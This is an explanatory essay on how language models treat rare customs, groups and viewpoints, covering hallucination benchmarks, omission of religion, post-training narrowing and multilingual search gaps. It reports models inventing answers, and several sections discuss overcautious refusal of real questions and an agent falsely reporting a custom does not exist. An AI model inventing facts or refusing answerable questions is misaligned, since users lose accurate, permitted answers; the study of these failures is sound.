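In the riddle test, models made up answers far more often than they admitted ignorance. Although instructed to answer "I don't know" when they didn't know, they did so in only 0.8% of the answers scored by people or simple rules. About 24% were made up or irrelevant, but this figure is approximate because native speakers often disagreed about which kind of error an answer contained. Riddles also presuppose that an answer exists, so they give models little opportunity to deny anything.

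Language models differ widely in which mistake they tend to make when asked about little-known people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models mostly answer "unknown", while others always produce a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person.

How well known a place is may also affect how models answer questions about it. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, invented businesses and events, set them in real cities and countries, and asked models about them. They sorted the places into three groups by how often books mention them. Models most often accepted the inventions as real when the place was moderately well known. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the appendix and the explanation support this result.) Bang and colleagues suggest that models can detect that they lack information about obscure places and have enough information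 about famous ones to identify a fake, but are unsure how complete their information is for places in between.

If this holds for customs, a model would be most likely to invent a custom for a middling provincial region, and most likely to decline to answer or deny that a custom exists for the hill farmers' valley. But the test included no real businesses in the same places, so a model that declined every question about an obscure valley would score very well, even if it would also decline questions about real businesses there.

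### Made-up concepts

Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench measures how models respond to concepts that almost certainly don't exist. It contains 62,411 made-up concepts, which a program assembled from pieces of real ones. For example, the program turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and used the pattern of a battle's name to produce "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen tested 23 models and counted a failure whenever a model treated a made-up concept as real.

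Six small open models answered questions about the full set. They failed 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Overall failure rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a more capable commercial model, showed the same pattern on a sample of made-up terms, failing 42% of the time on meaning and 6% on existence.

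The wording of a question could therefore determine which mistake the model makes when answering the irrigation planner. "Why do the farmers rest their fields every seventh year?" assumes the custom exists and invites an invented reason, while "Do the farmers rest their fields every seventh year?" makes it easier for the model to answer "no". The PhantomBench study did not include questions about customs, so this is a prediction based on how models treat invented terms and events.

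Larger models were not reliably better, and a model that can recall more can apparently also make up more convincing false answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave a meaning for 51% of made-up terms, compared with 26% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen 3 family, failures mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion.

Models also sometimes gave false information about something related when they declined to answer. Jung and Gonen found this in 11 of the 64 such answers they read. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no well-known event had that name, then offered a story about a Delta plane and a derailment near Atlanta.

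### When no match means "non-existent"

Jung and Gonen searched a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens for exact matches. The program first generated 109,573 candidates, of which 31,001 were in the collection, including 3,402 that appeared exactly once. The benchmark would have labelled each of those 3,402 non-existent if the collection had lacked the one page that contained it.

Jung and Gonen acknowledge that the collection may have missed some real concepts, and that it ends in 2023. The web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as existing. They also had a model suggest other wordings for the concepts in that sample. For 6.9% of the concepts, at least one suggestion appeared in the collection, though some of these suggestions meant something slightly different. Removing the doubtful concepts changed each failure rate by less than two percentage points, so the labels are accurate enough for comparing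 models.

Models' judgments that a concept is made up are accurate largely because of where the test concepts came from. A program that joins "entermolecule" to "chemistry" is unlikely to name anything real, so the prior probability that the concept exists is low, as it is for Russell's teapot. Technical terms are also well documented. Customs that people ask about because somebody has seen them are more likely to exist and less well documented.

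Suppose 300 of 1,000 machine-made terms are real and the collection covers 95% of real terms. It will miss 15, so about 2% of the "non-existent" labels will be wrong. Now suppose the same rule is applied to 1,000 customs that travellers have asked about in places like the hill farmers' valley, and 500 of them are real. If the collection covers 6% of real customs, as in the earlier example, it will miss 470, and about 48% of the "non-existent" labels will be wrong.

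### What such labels could teach

Jung and Gonen used their labels to test models, not to train them. A developer who trained on them would have to choose what the model should reply, and the benchmark's scoring doesn't help with that choice because it accepts both "I'm not familiar with this term" and "There is no such term". Either reply is fine for "entermolecule chemistry", but the resting year is a real term, so the first reply would be honest and the second would be false.

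Models treat rare real things much as they treat invented ones. Jung and Gonen compared made-up concepts with real ones that appear at most 15 times in the collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the rates at which models declined to answer correlated at 0.78 between made-up and rare concepts, but only 0.31 between made-up and common ones. Models also declined in similar ways for made-up and rare concepts, and in quite different ways for common ones.

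Jung and Gonen take this as a reason to use made-up concepts as a stand-in for rare ones, which is sensible for measuring invention. It is also a reason to worry about training. If a model has no good internal sign that separates an invented term from a real custom it has barely read about, training it to deny invented terms will probably make it deny such customs too. Training it to say "I don't recognise this, but my sources may not cover it" would also affect how it responds to real customs, but would do little harm.

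Existing training encourages both caution and guessing. Badhe and colleagues describe how preference training can teach models to hedge or decline on obscure questions, because it penalizes wrong answers more than vague ones. Scoring rules that reward guessing encourage models to answer even when they are unsure.

### Whether caution extends to real things

In PhantomBench, the models that most often declined to answer questions about made-up concepts also tended to decline more often on common real ones. Bang and colleagues, who provide clearer figures, asked 13 models short questions with answers on Wikipedia, which most of the models had presumably trained on. They separately asked about invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products.

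| Model | Declined to answer about a real thing | Accepted an invented thing as real |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 13% |

Across all 13 models, the two rates have a rank correlation of about −0.82. A low rate of invention is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't, since it may just decline often. Llama 3.1 8B has a low rate of invention in the right-hand column, but it also declined five in six questions about real things.

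These models date from 2024, and newer ones may strike a better balance. The planner also can't learn from either test how often a model denies that a real custom exists, because the figures only measure how often it says it doesn't know. HalluLens counts an attempt to correct the question as an answer, so it would group the denial of a real thing with all other wrong answers. PhantomBench sorts the ways of declining into five kinds, none of which is flat denial.

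Reducing one mistake doesn't have to increase the other, however. Claude 3 Haiku declined more questions about real things than Llama 3.1 405B did, yet it also accepted nearly six times as many made-up ones. Developers can reduce both mistakes by making a model better at recognising what it has learned, whereas only making it more cautious will exchange one mistake for the other.

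## Which viewpoints models leave out of their answers

Suppose officials invite comments from the valley on the irrigation scheme and receive 1,000, of which 30 mention the resting year. One official asks a language model for a one-page summary. The summary covers water prices, canal routes and compensation, but not the resting year. The model had the farmers' comments in its input, so the omission happened at the last of the six steps, where a model has a record and doesn't mention it.

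*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested models on a similar task. Participants gave their opinions on US tariff policy and on how AI changes life, and said whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. When models summarised 1,000 opinions, every model represented participants who thought they were in the minority less well than the others. For tariffs, the researchers attribute this to the small number of minority responses, which made them easier to overlook. A short summary has to omit something, and rare comments are often the right ones to omit, but 30 farmers who will leave their fields bare could change the scheme's budget more than 300 complaints about canal routes.

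### How later training narrows the range

Post-training makes preferred answers more likely and the alternatives rarer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* how a slight preference can grow into near-total dominance. In a common form of this training, the developer maximises a reward learned from people's preferences, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If answers from one perspective earn Δ more reward than answers from another, optimal training multiplies the odds of the first perspective over the second by exp(βΔ), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

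Suppose a pretrained model mentions religion in 30% of its answers about grief, and 55% of raters prefer the answers that don't mention it. A reward model fitted in the usual way would score the answers without religion higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

| β | Answers that mention religion |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.8% |

Almost half the raters preferred the answers with religion in them, yet with a weak enough penalty those answers practically disappear.

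Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism against collectivism, and rewarded only one side. After a small part of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they became unable to give the other side's answer even when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer that was. A little extra training in recognising it raised one model's success at following such instructions from near zero to over 90%, and the model still largely chose the rewarded side by default.

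The experiment used deliberately lopsided training, whereas developers of real chatbots combine many objectives, so it shows what can happen but not how far it has happened. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also cites contrary evidence, in which preference-trained models gave more varied answers than the comparison models when researchers counted only high-quality answers. So some of the variety that training removes probably consists of bad answers.

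### Whose opinions models express

The best-known early evidence on how well models represent the opinions of whole groups is OpinionQA, a 2023 test that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew Research Center polls. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. The typical gap between a model's answers and a group's was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and instructing a model to answer as a member of the group did not remove it. Models did especially poorly at reflecting the opinions of people aged 65 and over and of widowed people. These two results may largely overlap, since most widowed Americans are old. Some models trained on human feedback also leaned left.

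Nobody seems to have rerun OpinionQA on current models. The closest recent work, *Necessary for What?* (2026), also uses Pew data, but has models answer as respondents with a given profile. The best models reproduced about 60% of the differences between groups. They handled income fairly well and religion badly. In the poll, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. Given the respondent's religion, seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely than Catholics to say this.

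Newer studies don't support a fixed list of badly represented groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier study based on the World Values Survey and added newer models. The models' answers were fairly close to those of each demographic group, with a median accuracy of 0.83 out of 1. But the median score for how well they reproduced the similarities and differences between groups was only about 0.06. A model can therefore come close to a country's average while misrepresenting how, for example, its widows and students differ. Training on Mexican survey answers moved models closer to the Mexican average but didn't make them more accurate about the differences between groups within Mexico.

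Models can also represent large groups badly. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), the model DeepSeek-V3 did poorly at simulating Chinese opinions about capitalism, mainly because it misjudged people without a degree and people on low incomes, who were 43.9% of the population studied. Researchers disagree about how well models represent demographic groups overall. Sen, Lutz and colleagues reviewed 211 papers on the question in *Missing the Margins*, and only 29% reached positive conclusions.

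All of these surveys make a model pick from a list of options. They can show that a model expresses the wrong opinion for a group, but not which opinions it might leave out in ordinary use, when nobody supplies a list.

### The AllFaith benchmark

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tried to directly measure omissive bias, which they define as a systematic failure to mention a relevant perspective. Their AllFaith benchmark, released in May 2026, has 150 questions about everyday ethics and personal troubles, such as whether friends may lie to each other or how to save a marriage after infidelity. None mentions religion. The team put each question once to 27 models, without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and had another model check the answers.

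Any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader was enough to earn full marks. In slides from CEFE-AI (2026), the consortium of universities behind the benchmark, a long answer about happiness gets the top score for even a passing reference to Buddhism. The models still averaged only 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

Scarce data can't explain why models tend not to mention religion. Religion is one of the best-documented subjects, and in many small languages Bible-related pages make up much of the available training text. A religious group that publishes little would be affected both by this tendency and by the shortage of text about its views.

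Some differences between models also seem to come from post-training. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion far more than most. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, David Wingate, the benchmark's lead author, guessed that developers pretrain on much the same text and that the difference arises later, though he accepted that nobody outside the companies can tell. He has found almost nothing about religion in the published principles of OpenAI and Anthropic, and suspects the omission was unintentional. The grief example above shows how a slight preference among raters could cause such an omission. A direct test would be to ask the same model the 150 questions before and after post-training.

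### How much of the gap is real

The benchmark's most widely reported claim, that models mention religion much less than people expect, comes from the survey that accompanies it. Wingate and colleagues gave 1,125 US adults ten questions each and asked whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes").

The choice of questions inflates the gap. The team asked people and models about 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. If the gaps on all 343 had been spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the average gap would be 0.40, but the average for the top 150 would be about 0.63. The 343 were not a neutral sample either, because the automatic filter that picked most of them from real chat logs was set to keep only questions where religion would probably belong in a strong answer. This is a reasonable way to find questions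 on which models fail, but it can't show how often they fail in general.

The survey and the model test also measure different things, as the paper acknowledges. Respondents were told to imagine a conversation "between two ordinary people" rather than a reply from a chatbot, and they rated what they would expect, not what they would want. An atheist in a devout town may well expect religious advice and dislike getting it. The average rating was around 3, which meant "Maybe". Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reported this as a finding that most people expect religious perspectives in such answers, which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. Having people answer the questions themselves and counting how many bring up religion would give a better baseline.

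Models mention religion only slightly more often on the questions where people expect it more, with a correlation of 0.257 across the 343 questions. This comparison depends less on the scales.

The respondents were all American, and the more religious ones expected more religion in answers, so the same survey would probably find a smaller gap in Sweden and a larger one in Nigeria. The researchers come mostly from Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all faith-based, and 26 of the 150 questions come from Latter-day Saint materials. Anyone can repeat the count of mentions, so this is no reason to doubt it, but it matters more for the judgement of what a good answer lacks. For example, the researchers fault an answer to "How old is the universe?" that gives 13.8 billion years because it leaves out creation narratives.

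The scoring also has a problem. Another example answer, from GPT-5.4, is meant to show a complete absence of religion, but it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The scoring rule gives full marks for any religious leader, so that phrase arguably should have counted.

The paper also contradicts itself about which themes do worst. Its abstract states that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about meaning and death than for practical troubles such as grief. Its results section reports higher scores for grief and happiness and lower ones for ethics and meaning, but its discussion then lists grief and happiness among the lowest. The figures in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* and Deseret News (2026) support the results section:

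| Theme | People expecting religion | Answers mentioning it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% | Axios |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% | Axios |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% | Axios |
| Existential or metaphysical questions | 53% | 3% | Deseret News |

Even these don't quite agree, since Axios gives 5% as the lowest figure for any topic. The team's choice of questions may explain the contradiction. If models often mentioned religion when asked about death, those questions had a small mismatch and the team would have dropped them, leaving only the existential questions where models didn't mention religion. The abstract could then be right about the 343 questions but wrong about the 150. Neither ranking of themes is safe to quote until someone publishes both sets of figures side by side.

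The basic observation still holds. The paper reports that models generally don't refer to religion across the full 343 questions, even though most of those questions were selected as ones where it belongs. How far this falls short of what people expect or want is unknown.

### Advice on changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same consortium, looked at what models include when the user brings up religion first. A simulated user who had always belonged to one religious category said they felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 categories, including atheist and agnostic, make 182 ordered pairs, and 20 models gave 3,640 answers. Another model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings agreed closely with those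 of six people.

All 20 models encouraged joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. The models disagreed on most other categories. Some strongly favoured Buddhism and others strongly disfavoured it, so its average looks neutral. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while the rest tended to encourage whatever the user proposed.

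On average, models were more supportive of leaving atheism than of adopting it, which is not what one would expect if they avoided religion out of hostility. The result fits better with Wingate's suggestion that models treat religion as a subject of its own and not as a source of practical advice.

Whether the asymmetries are unfair is harder to settle. In the interview with Sinai and Synapses, Wingate called them a form of bias and said the target should be zero. The paper is more careful. Some religions don't seek converts, and some ask much more of their members than others, so a model could have good reasons to treat them differently. Jehovah's Witnesses do shun many people who leave, and a person thinking of joining would want to know that. But an answer with an accurate warning can still be lopsided if the model leaves out what current members value, or leaves out comparable drawbacks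 when the user asks about another faith. The Witnesses publish a great deal about themselves, so a lack of material from them is probably not the cause. Wingate guesses that models picked up a lot of hostile commentary from the web and that no developer ever looked for the result, as developers eventually did for antisemitism and Islamophobia.

The study left out tribal and folk religions, so it doesn't show how a model would advise a young hill farmer considering giving up her grandparents' ceremonies.

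### What an answer should include

Any answer omits most of what could be said about its topic, so calling an omission a bias requires a standard for what the answer should have included. People in this dispute use at least four such standards, often without distinguishing them.

AllFaith uses a standard of expected relevance, under which an answer should mention what people would expect it to mention. This bases the standard on the public's expectations rather than a developer's preferences. But people can only expect views they have heard of. Few Americans would expect an answer about soil to mention the custom of resting land every seventh year in a valley they don't know, so a model could always omit that custom and still score perfectly by this standard.

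Population share would give each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Supporters of more religious content often point out that at least three-quarters of the world's people identify with a religion. A developer could build this standard into training with a method proposed by Dierking and colleagues, which lets the developer set a target mix of perspectives and then maximises reward while keeping the model near that mix. The method changes how often each perspective appears but not which answers count as best within it, and they have tried it only in two small experiments. The developer would still have to choose which population to count, since the hill farmers make up all of their valley's population but a tiny share of the world's. Proportional space is also wrong for questions of fact, where it produces false balance. For example, the universe is 13.8 billion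 years old even if many people believe otherwise.

Expert judgement works well for deciding what an answer about the age of the universe should include. It works much less well for a question about how to forgive a husband, because a therapist and a rabbi are both experts on that and would include different things. The choice of experts therefore largely determines the answer. Experts also work from the same literature that omits communities whose views are undocumented.

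Relying on user preference avoids most of these problems. Wingate suggests that the model could add one sentence noting that there are religious perspectives on the question and offering to explore them. This would satisfy many religious users with little inconvenience to anyone else. It works only if the model can take up the perspective when the user accepts, an ability that one-sided training damaged in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues. The user also has to know that there is something to ask for.

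Defenders of the present default of leaving religion out reasonably object that someone in grief who asks a chatbot for help has not asked for a religion, and that a model that brings one up has to choose which. AllFaith gives full marks for a passing reference to Buddhism, but that reference does nothing for a Pentecostal widow. CEFE-AI states in its slides that its work is not a proselytising effort, yet its list of things AI could do includes amplifying the good in religion, which goes well beyond mentioning it. DZ Kalman, who interviewed Wingate, worried that the project treats religion as a special interest seeking better treatment. Wingate fairly replies to the default's defenders that advice drawn only from therapy and self-help also reflects a view of life, and that leaving religion out of hundreds of millions of conversations is not neutral.

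No single standard suits every question. Expert judgement should determine what a model states as fact, and population share is useful when the user asks what people in some place believe. For personal advice, a brief offer that the user can ignore seems the best option. The hill farmers do badly under all four standards unless somebody asks about them specifically and the model has learned something about them.

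### How silence becomes a denial

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires. If a teacher reports that some of the class passed, parents conclude that some failed, although she never said so. Readers of a chatbot's answer make the same kind of inference. Suppose the irrigation planner asks how the valley's farmers keep their soil fertile, and the model lists manure, terraces and a bean crop. Every item is true and the list doesn't rule out other practices, but the planner will probably read it as an absence claim and conclude that the farmers don't rest their fields.

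How much the planner should lower their estimate that the custom exists depends on how often an answer like this would mention it if it were real. At AllFaith's rate for religion, about 8%, an omission should lower a prior of 0.5 only to 0.48. If the planner assumes that a good answer would include the custom nine times in ten, they will lower their estimate to 0.09. The model makes this mistake more likely by writing fluently, as if the list were complete, without indicating that it is a selection.

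A reader who already knows about a view is unlikely to conclude that it doesn't exist because an answer omits it. Someone who gets purely practical advice about an affair, for example, still knows that Christianity has a position on adultery. They may come to think that religion is irrelevant, which is the harm that worries Wingate and colleagues. The planner lacks this background knowledge, and the answer may be the only thing he ever reads about the valley. AllFaith measures omissions that readers can most easily fill in themselves. A benchmark for little-known customs would have to begin by asking the people who keep them what a complete answer contains.

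## What web search finds and misses

A model that can't recall the resting year may still find it by searching the web. To do so, it has to decide to search, choose a query in some language, get a page that mentions the custom among the top results, open that page and use it. The search can fail at any of these steps, and some agents then report that the resting year never happened. A later section covers this error.

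### Whether the model searches at all

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) compared the sources that three free products gave for mental health questions in June and July 2026. The products were ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above Google's search results). The researchers asked in seven languages about diagnosing depression, help with suicidal thoughts and trustworthy information, putting each question to each product ten times. Half the prompts also asked for a list of sources.

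ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources per answer in English and 4.3 in Twi, a major language of Ghana. It gave no sources in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones. Google gave none in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity's average was between 8.6 and 10.2 in all seven languages.

Much of the difference between ChatGPT and Perplexity probably comes from the products themselves. Perplexity shows a nearly fixed number of sources, while ChatGPT appears to search only some of the time. A shortage of pages in Twi is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's low average, because Perplexity did not run short. A shortage can't explain ChatGPT's empty Japanese answers either, because the Japanese web is enormous.

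A second test supports this explanation. The researchers sent the same questions to gpt-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model for developers, and let it decide when to search. It searched for 88.4% of the prompts that asked for sources and 12.1% of those that didn't. The researchers' separate figures for English imply that, without a request for sources, it searched for 19 of 100 English prompts and 4 of 90 in other languages, though the comparison is rough because the English set had more questions. When it didn't search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model runs the free version of ChatGPT, so this evidence is only suggestive. But the irrigation planner can't assume that an answer without sources followed a search, and asking for sources may prompt one.

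A steady number of sources doesn't prove good coverage either, because a product that always shows about nine will show whatever ranks highest. Across the three products, 37.6% of the sources for Twi questions were in Twi or on a Ghanaian domain, and only 2.5% were on a Ghanaian domain. The samples are also small. Each product gave 30 answers per language, so the 33% is ten answers. Everyone who entered the questions was in the United States, which may have reduced the number of local sources.

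### The words and language of the query

Products that search usually turn the user's question into several queries. *ChatGPT searches in English*, a report by the analytics firm Peec AI on more than 10 million prompts, found that 43% of ChatGPT's background queries for non-English prompts were in English. This matters to many ChatGPT users, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English.

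Adding an English query is sensible because an anthropologist may have described the custom in English, but searching only in English is risky. *SCOPE* (2025) describes an agent that often did this, for example searching for "Dai Wangshu" but not for the name in Chinese characters. The agent also stuck to one term within English, searching baseball statistics for "walks" and missing data listed under "base on balls".

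Newer models do change languages, but they often choose the wrong ones. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 puzzles that require names from at least two languages. One leads to the town of Čelinac through a church that the benchmark's database names in French but not Serbian, and a person it names in Serbian but not French. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7% of the puzzles. Among the failures the researchers could classify, the model stayed in the language of the question or got stuck in English in only 5.8%, switched to a language that didn't help in 22.2%, and tried some but not all of the necessary languages in 37.8%.

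A model looking for the resting year would also have to choose whether to search in the farmers' language, the national language or the language of a former colonial power. Its task would be harder than the puzzles, which use only names in the database.

Even in the right language, a query needs a spelling that the page uses. In *MARS*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) had models search text in several languages for exact matches. When the models translated the names themselves, 32.2% of searches returned nothing. The figure was 39.0% with an external translation and 24.3% with names taken from the documents. Ordinary search engines handle variant spellings better than exact matching does, but probably not rare ones. Taking names from documents also requires a document that gives the local name, often beside an English one, and the resting year may have no such document.

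Some queries exclude small sites by searching only a named website. According to tracking data quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the share of ChatGPT's queries restricted in this way jumped from under 0.5% to 16–17% on 8 August 2026. Going straight to an official site may well make answers more reliable, but such a query will find the village school's page only if the model already has the address of the school's site.

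### What the index returns

Search engines can also change a query or match it too loosely. In Search Engine Land's *The web is multilingual*, the search consultant Olya Ianovskaia complains that Google often corrects Belarusian queries to Russian and answers from Russian sources. This is one user's experience, but a word that only the hill farmers use seems at least as likely to be mistaken for a misspelling. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues found that a question about anxiety medicines returned a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic and Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise.

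The language of the query also has a large effect on which countries' pages appear. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, ran 120 health queries through Google with the location set to different countries. In four of them they compared English queries with translations:

| Location | Local share of sources, English query | Local share of sources, translated query |
|---|---|---|
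| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

Only the language changed between the two columns, so it very probably caused the increase. The paper describes the queries in the second column as being in each country's native language, but it lists translations only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. So the Malaysian queries were apparently in Chinese, and the result for Malay is unknown.

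Local sources made up 2.3% of results for English queries from India and 0.2% for those from Nigeria. These figures are probably too low, because Zha and Chang counted a source as local only if its web address ended in the country's own domain, such as .ng. A Nigerian hospital with a .com address would count as foreign. The study did not test any Indian or Nigerian language, so a query in Hindi or Hausa might return a much larger share of local sources.

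Relying on foreign sources is less of a problem for advice on blood pressure, which is much the same everywhere, than for a custom that only local writers are likely to mention. For local news, much of the shortage of local sources arises before a language model selects anything. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) queried search engines and language models about 1,901 news events in nine countries. When the query came from the country where the event happened and was in that country's language, search engines drew only 41.3% of their news sources from that country. For four language models with web search, the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The models were old or small, such as GPT-4o mini, so this additional loss may have changed since. The share of domestic sources generally rose with the number of websites registered under the country's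 domain, which suggests that publishing more local sites would help.

*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* summarises earlier research in which multilingual systems retrieved documents less well when the question was in another language, and chose English ones disproportionately. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, separated this problem from the difficulty of understanding the documents. They kept a set of hard questions in English and translated the documents that answered them into 11 languages. They then compared how a model did when it had to search for the documents and when it received them directly. The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were:

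| Language of the documents | Correct after searching | Correct when given the documents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| Seven languages with much digital text | 18.4% | 89.7% |
| Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu | 10.9% | 87.3% |

The model used documents in Wolof or Yoruba quite well once it had them, so most of the loss occurred in the search. Results for Japanese were as poor as for Zulu, at about 4%, so the amount of digital text was not the only factor. The scores for individual languages are imprecise because each had only about 70 questions. The test was also easier than real web search in one respect, because every answer was in the collection.

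### Pages that are found and not used

A page can appear in the search results without affecting the answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training ended. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna to check the claim that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's site.

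With its normal web search, Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, and relied on the short extracts in the search results. Walters and colleagues then gave seven model configurations the same saved results. Answers based on extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened and cited a page. Some of this gap may reflect differences between models, since the least accurate one also skipped pages most often.

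A direct test on sports claims gives better evidence that reading the relevant page helps. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in its prompt. Qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt, down from 16 when it had to search. Measurements inside three models suggest that such failures occur because the page strengthens the correct answer but does not weaken the old one enough.

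A two-line extract from a long report on the valley could easily leave out a passing mention of the resting year. Even if the model opened the report, it might still rely on its expectation that farmers rest their fields every second or third year. This second possibility is a guess, because Walters and colleagues studied specific facts that had gone out of date rather than general expectations.

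The user can't tell from the citations whether a chatbot failed to retrieve a page or retrieved it without citing it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to research that distinguishes the pages a chatbot appears to visit from those it cites. Language also affects which pages a model cites. In tests by Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's citations included 61% of the relevant documents when they were in English, but only about half after translation. The planner could read every cited page, find nothing about a resting year, and still not know whether the model had retrieved a page that mentions it.

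### Asking a different product

Repeating a search in one index covers the same pages, but another product may search different ones. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten Chinese and Western platforms. On average, two platforms shared roughly seven of their 20 most-cited sites, and pairs of one Chinese and one Western platform shared fewer.

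The share of sources with Chinese titles was 96% on Qwen and 94% on Wenxin, but only 37% on Kimi, which is also Chinese, and 24% on ChatGPT. According to an analysis by the trade publication Search Engine Land, ChatGPT strongly favours English pages, while Google's AI answers and Microsoft's Copilot do not.

A platform's ownership also affects which sites it cites. Wenxin, which belongs to Baidu, drew 24.4% of its citations from Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received on other platforms. Doubao drew 25.9% from sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance. Zha and Chang found that YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company, was the most-cited site in Google's US health answers.

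A question about a community in south-west China is worth putting to both a Chinese and a Western product. This helps less if the only accounts are in a third language. On every platform, under 1.2% of sources were in languages other than Chinese and English, which is unsurprising because the questions were in those two languages.

### What search cannot reach

In the worked example, only 15% of customs like the resting year are documented online. Even if a perfect search of everything online found nothing, the probability of the custom would therefore fall only from 0.5 to 0.46.

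Search indexes, like training crawls, miss some of what is online. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues inferred from the pattern of citations that non-English users are limited as much by what people have published and search engines have indexed as by what the products can retrieve. None of these audits measured how much of a small language's web the major indexes contain, so how much they miss is unknown.

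Recordings can be hard to find even when they are online, because search engines find audio mainly through the text around it, such as a title, description or transcript. If an archive uploads an hour-long recording of a farmer explaining the resting year and labels it only with a date, a search for the custom will almost certainly miss it. Adding one descriptive sentence could make it findable without a full transcript. Ianovskaia similarly suggests adding an English summary of 100 to 200 words to written pages in small languages. This would take little effort and could plausibly help, though she offers no test of it.

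### What an extra search is worth

The nearest thing to a measurement of cost comes from Lu and colleagues. They spread their documents evenly over 12 languages and ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort:

| Effort | Searches per question | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 | 9.6% |
| Medium | 14.2 | 24.6% |
| High | 29.3 | 34.1% |

Coverage rose much more slowly than cost. The first two searches each found nearly 5% of the documents, the next 12 each added about 1.2 percentage points, and the last 15 each added about 0.6. The model also reasoned for longer at higher effort, so the searches may not account for all of these gains.

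When the researchers added the model's own working notes to each query, the share found at medium effort rose from 24.6% to 27.6% without extra searches. At the high-effort rate, the same gain would have taken about five more searches per question. Changing the search method made a far larger difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 18% of the relevant documents with a method that matches words and 60% with one that compares meanings across languages.

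These figures are for more searches, not more languages, and nobody seems to have measured how coverage grows as a model adds languages one at a time. An invented example shows why the choice of language could matter more than the number of searches. Suppose 10% of the online accounts of customs like the resting year are in English, 60% in the national language and 30% in the farmers' own language. Suppose also that the first search in a language finds half of the accounts in that language, and a second finds half of the rest. Two English searches would find 7.5% of all the accounts, while one in English and one in the national language would find 35%.

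The second pair of searches takes about as much effort and finds nearly five times as much. It helps the planner mainly because it might find a farmer's account of the custom, and one good account could settle the question. If both searches found nothing, the probability that the custom exists would still be 0.49, because most such customs are never described online.

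## Whether models take an incomplete source for a complete one

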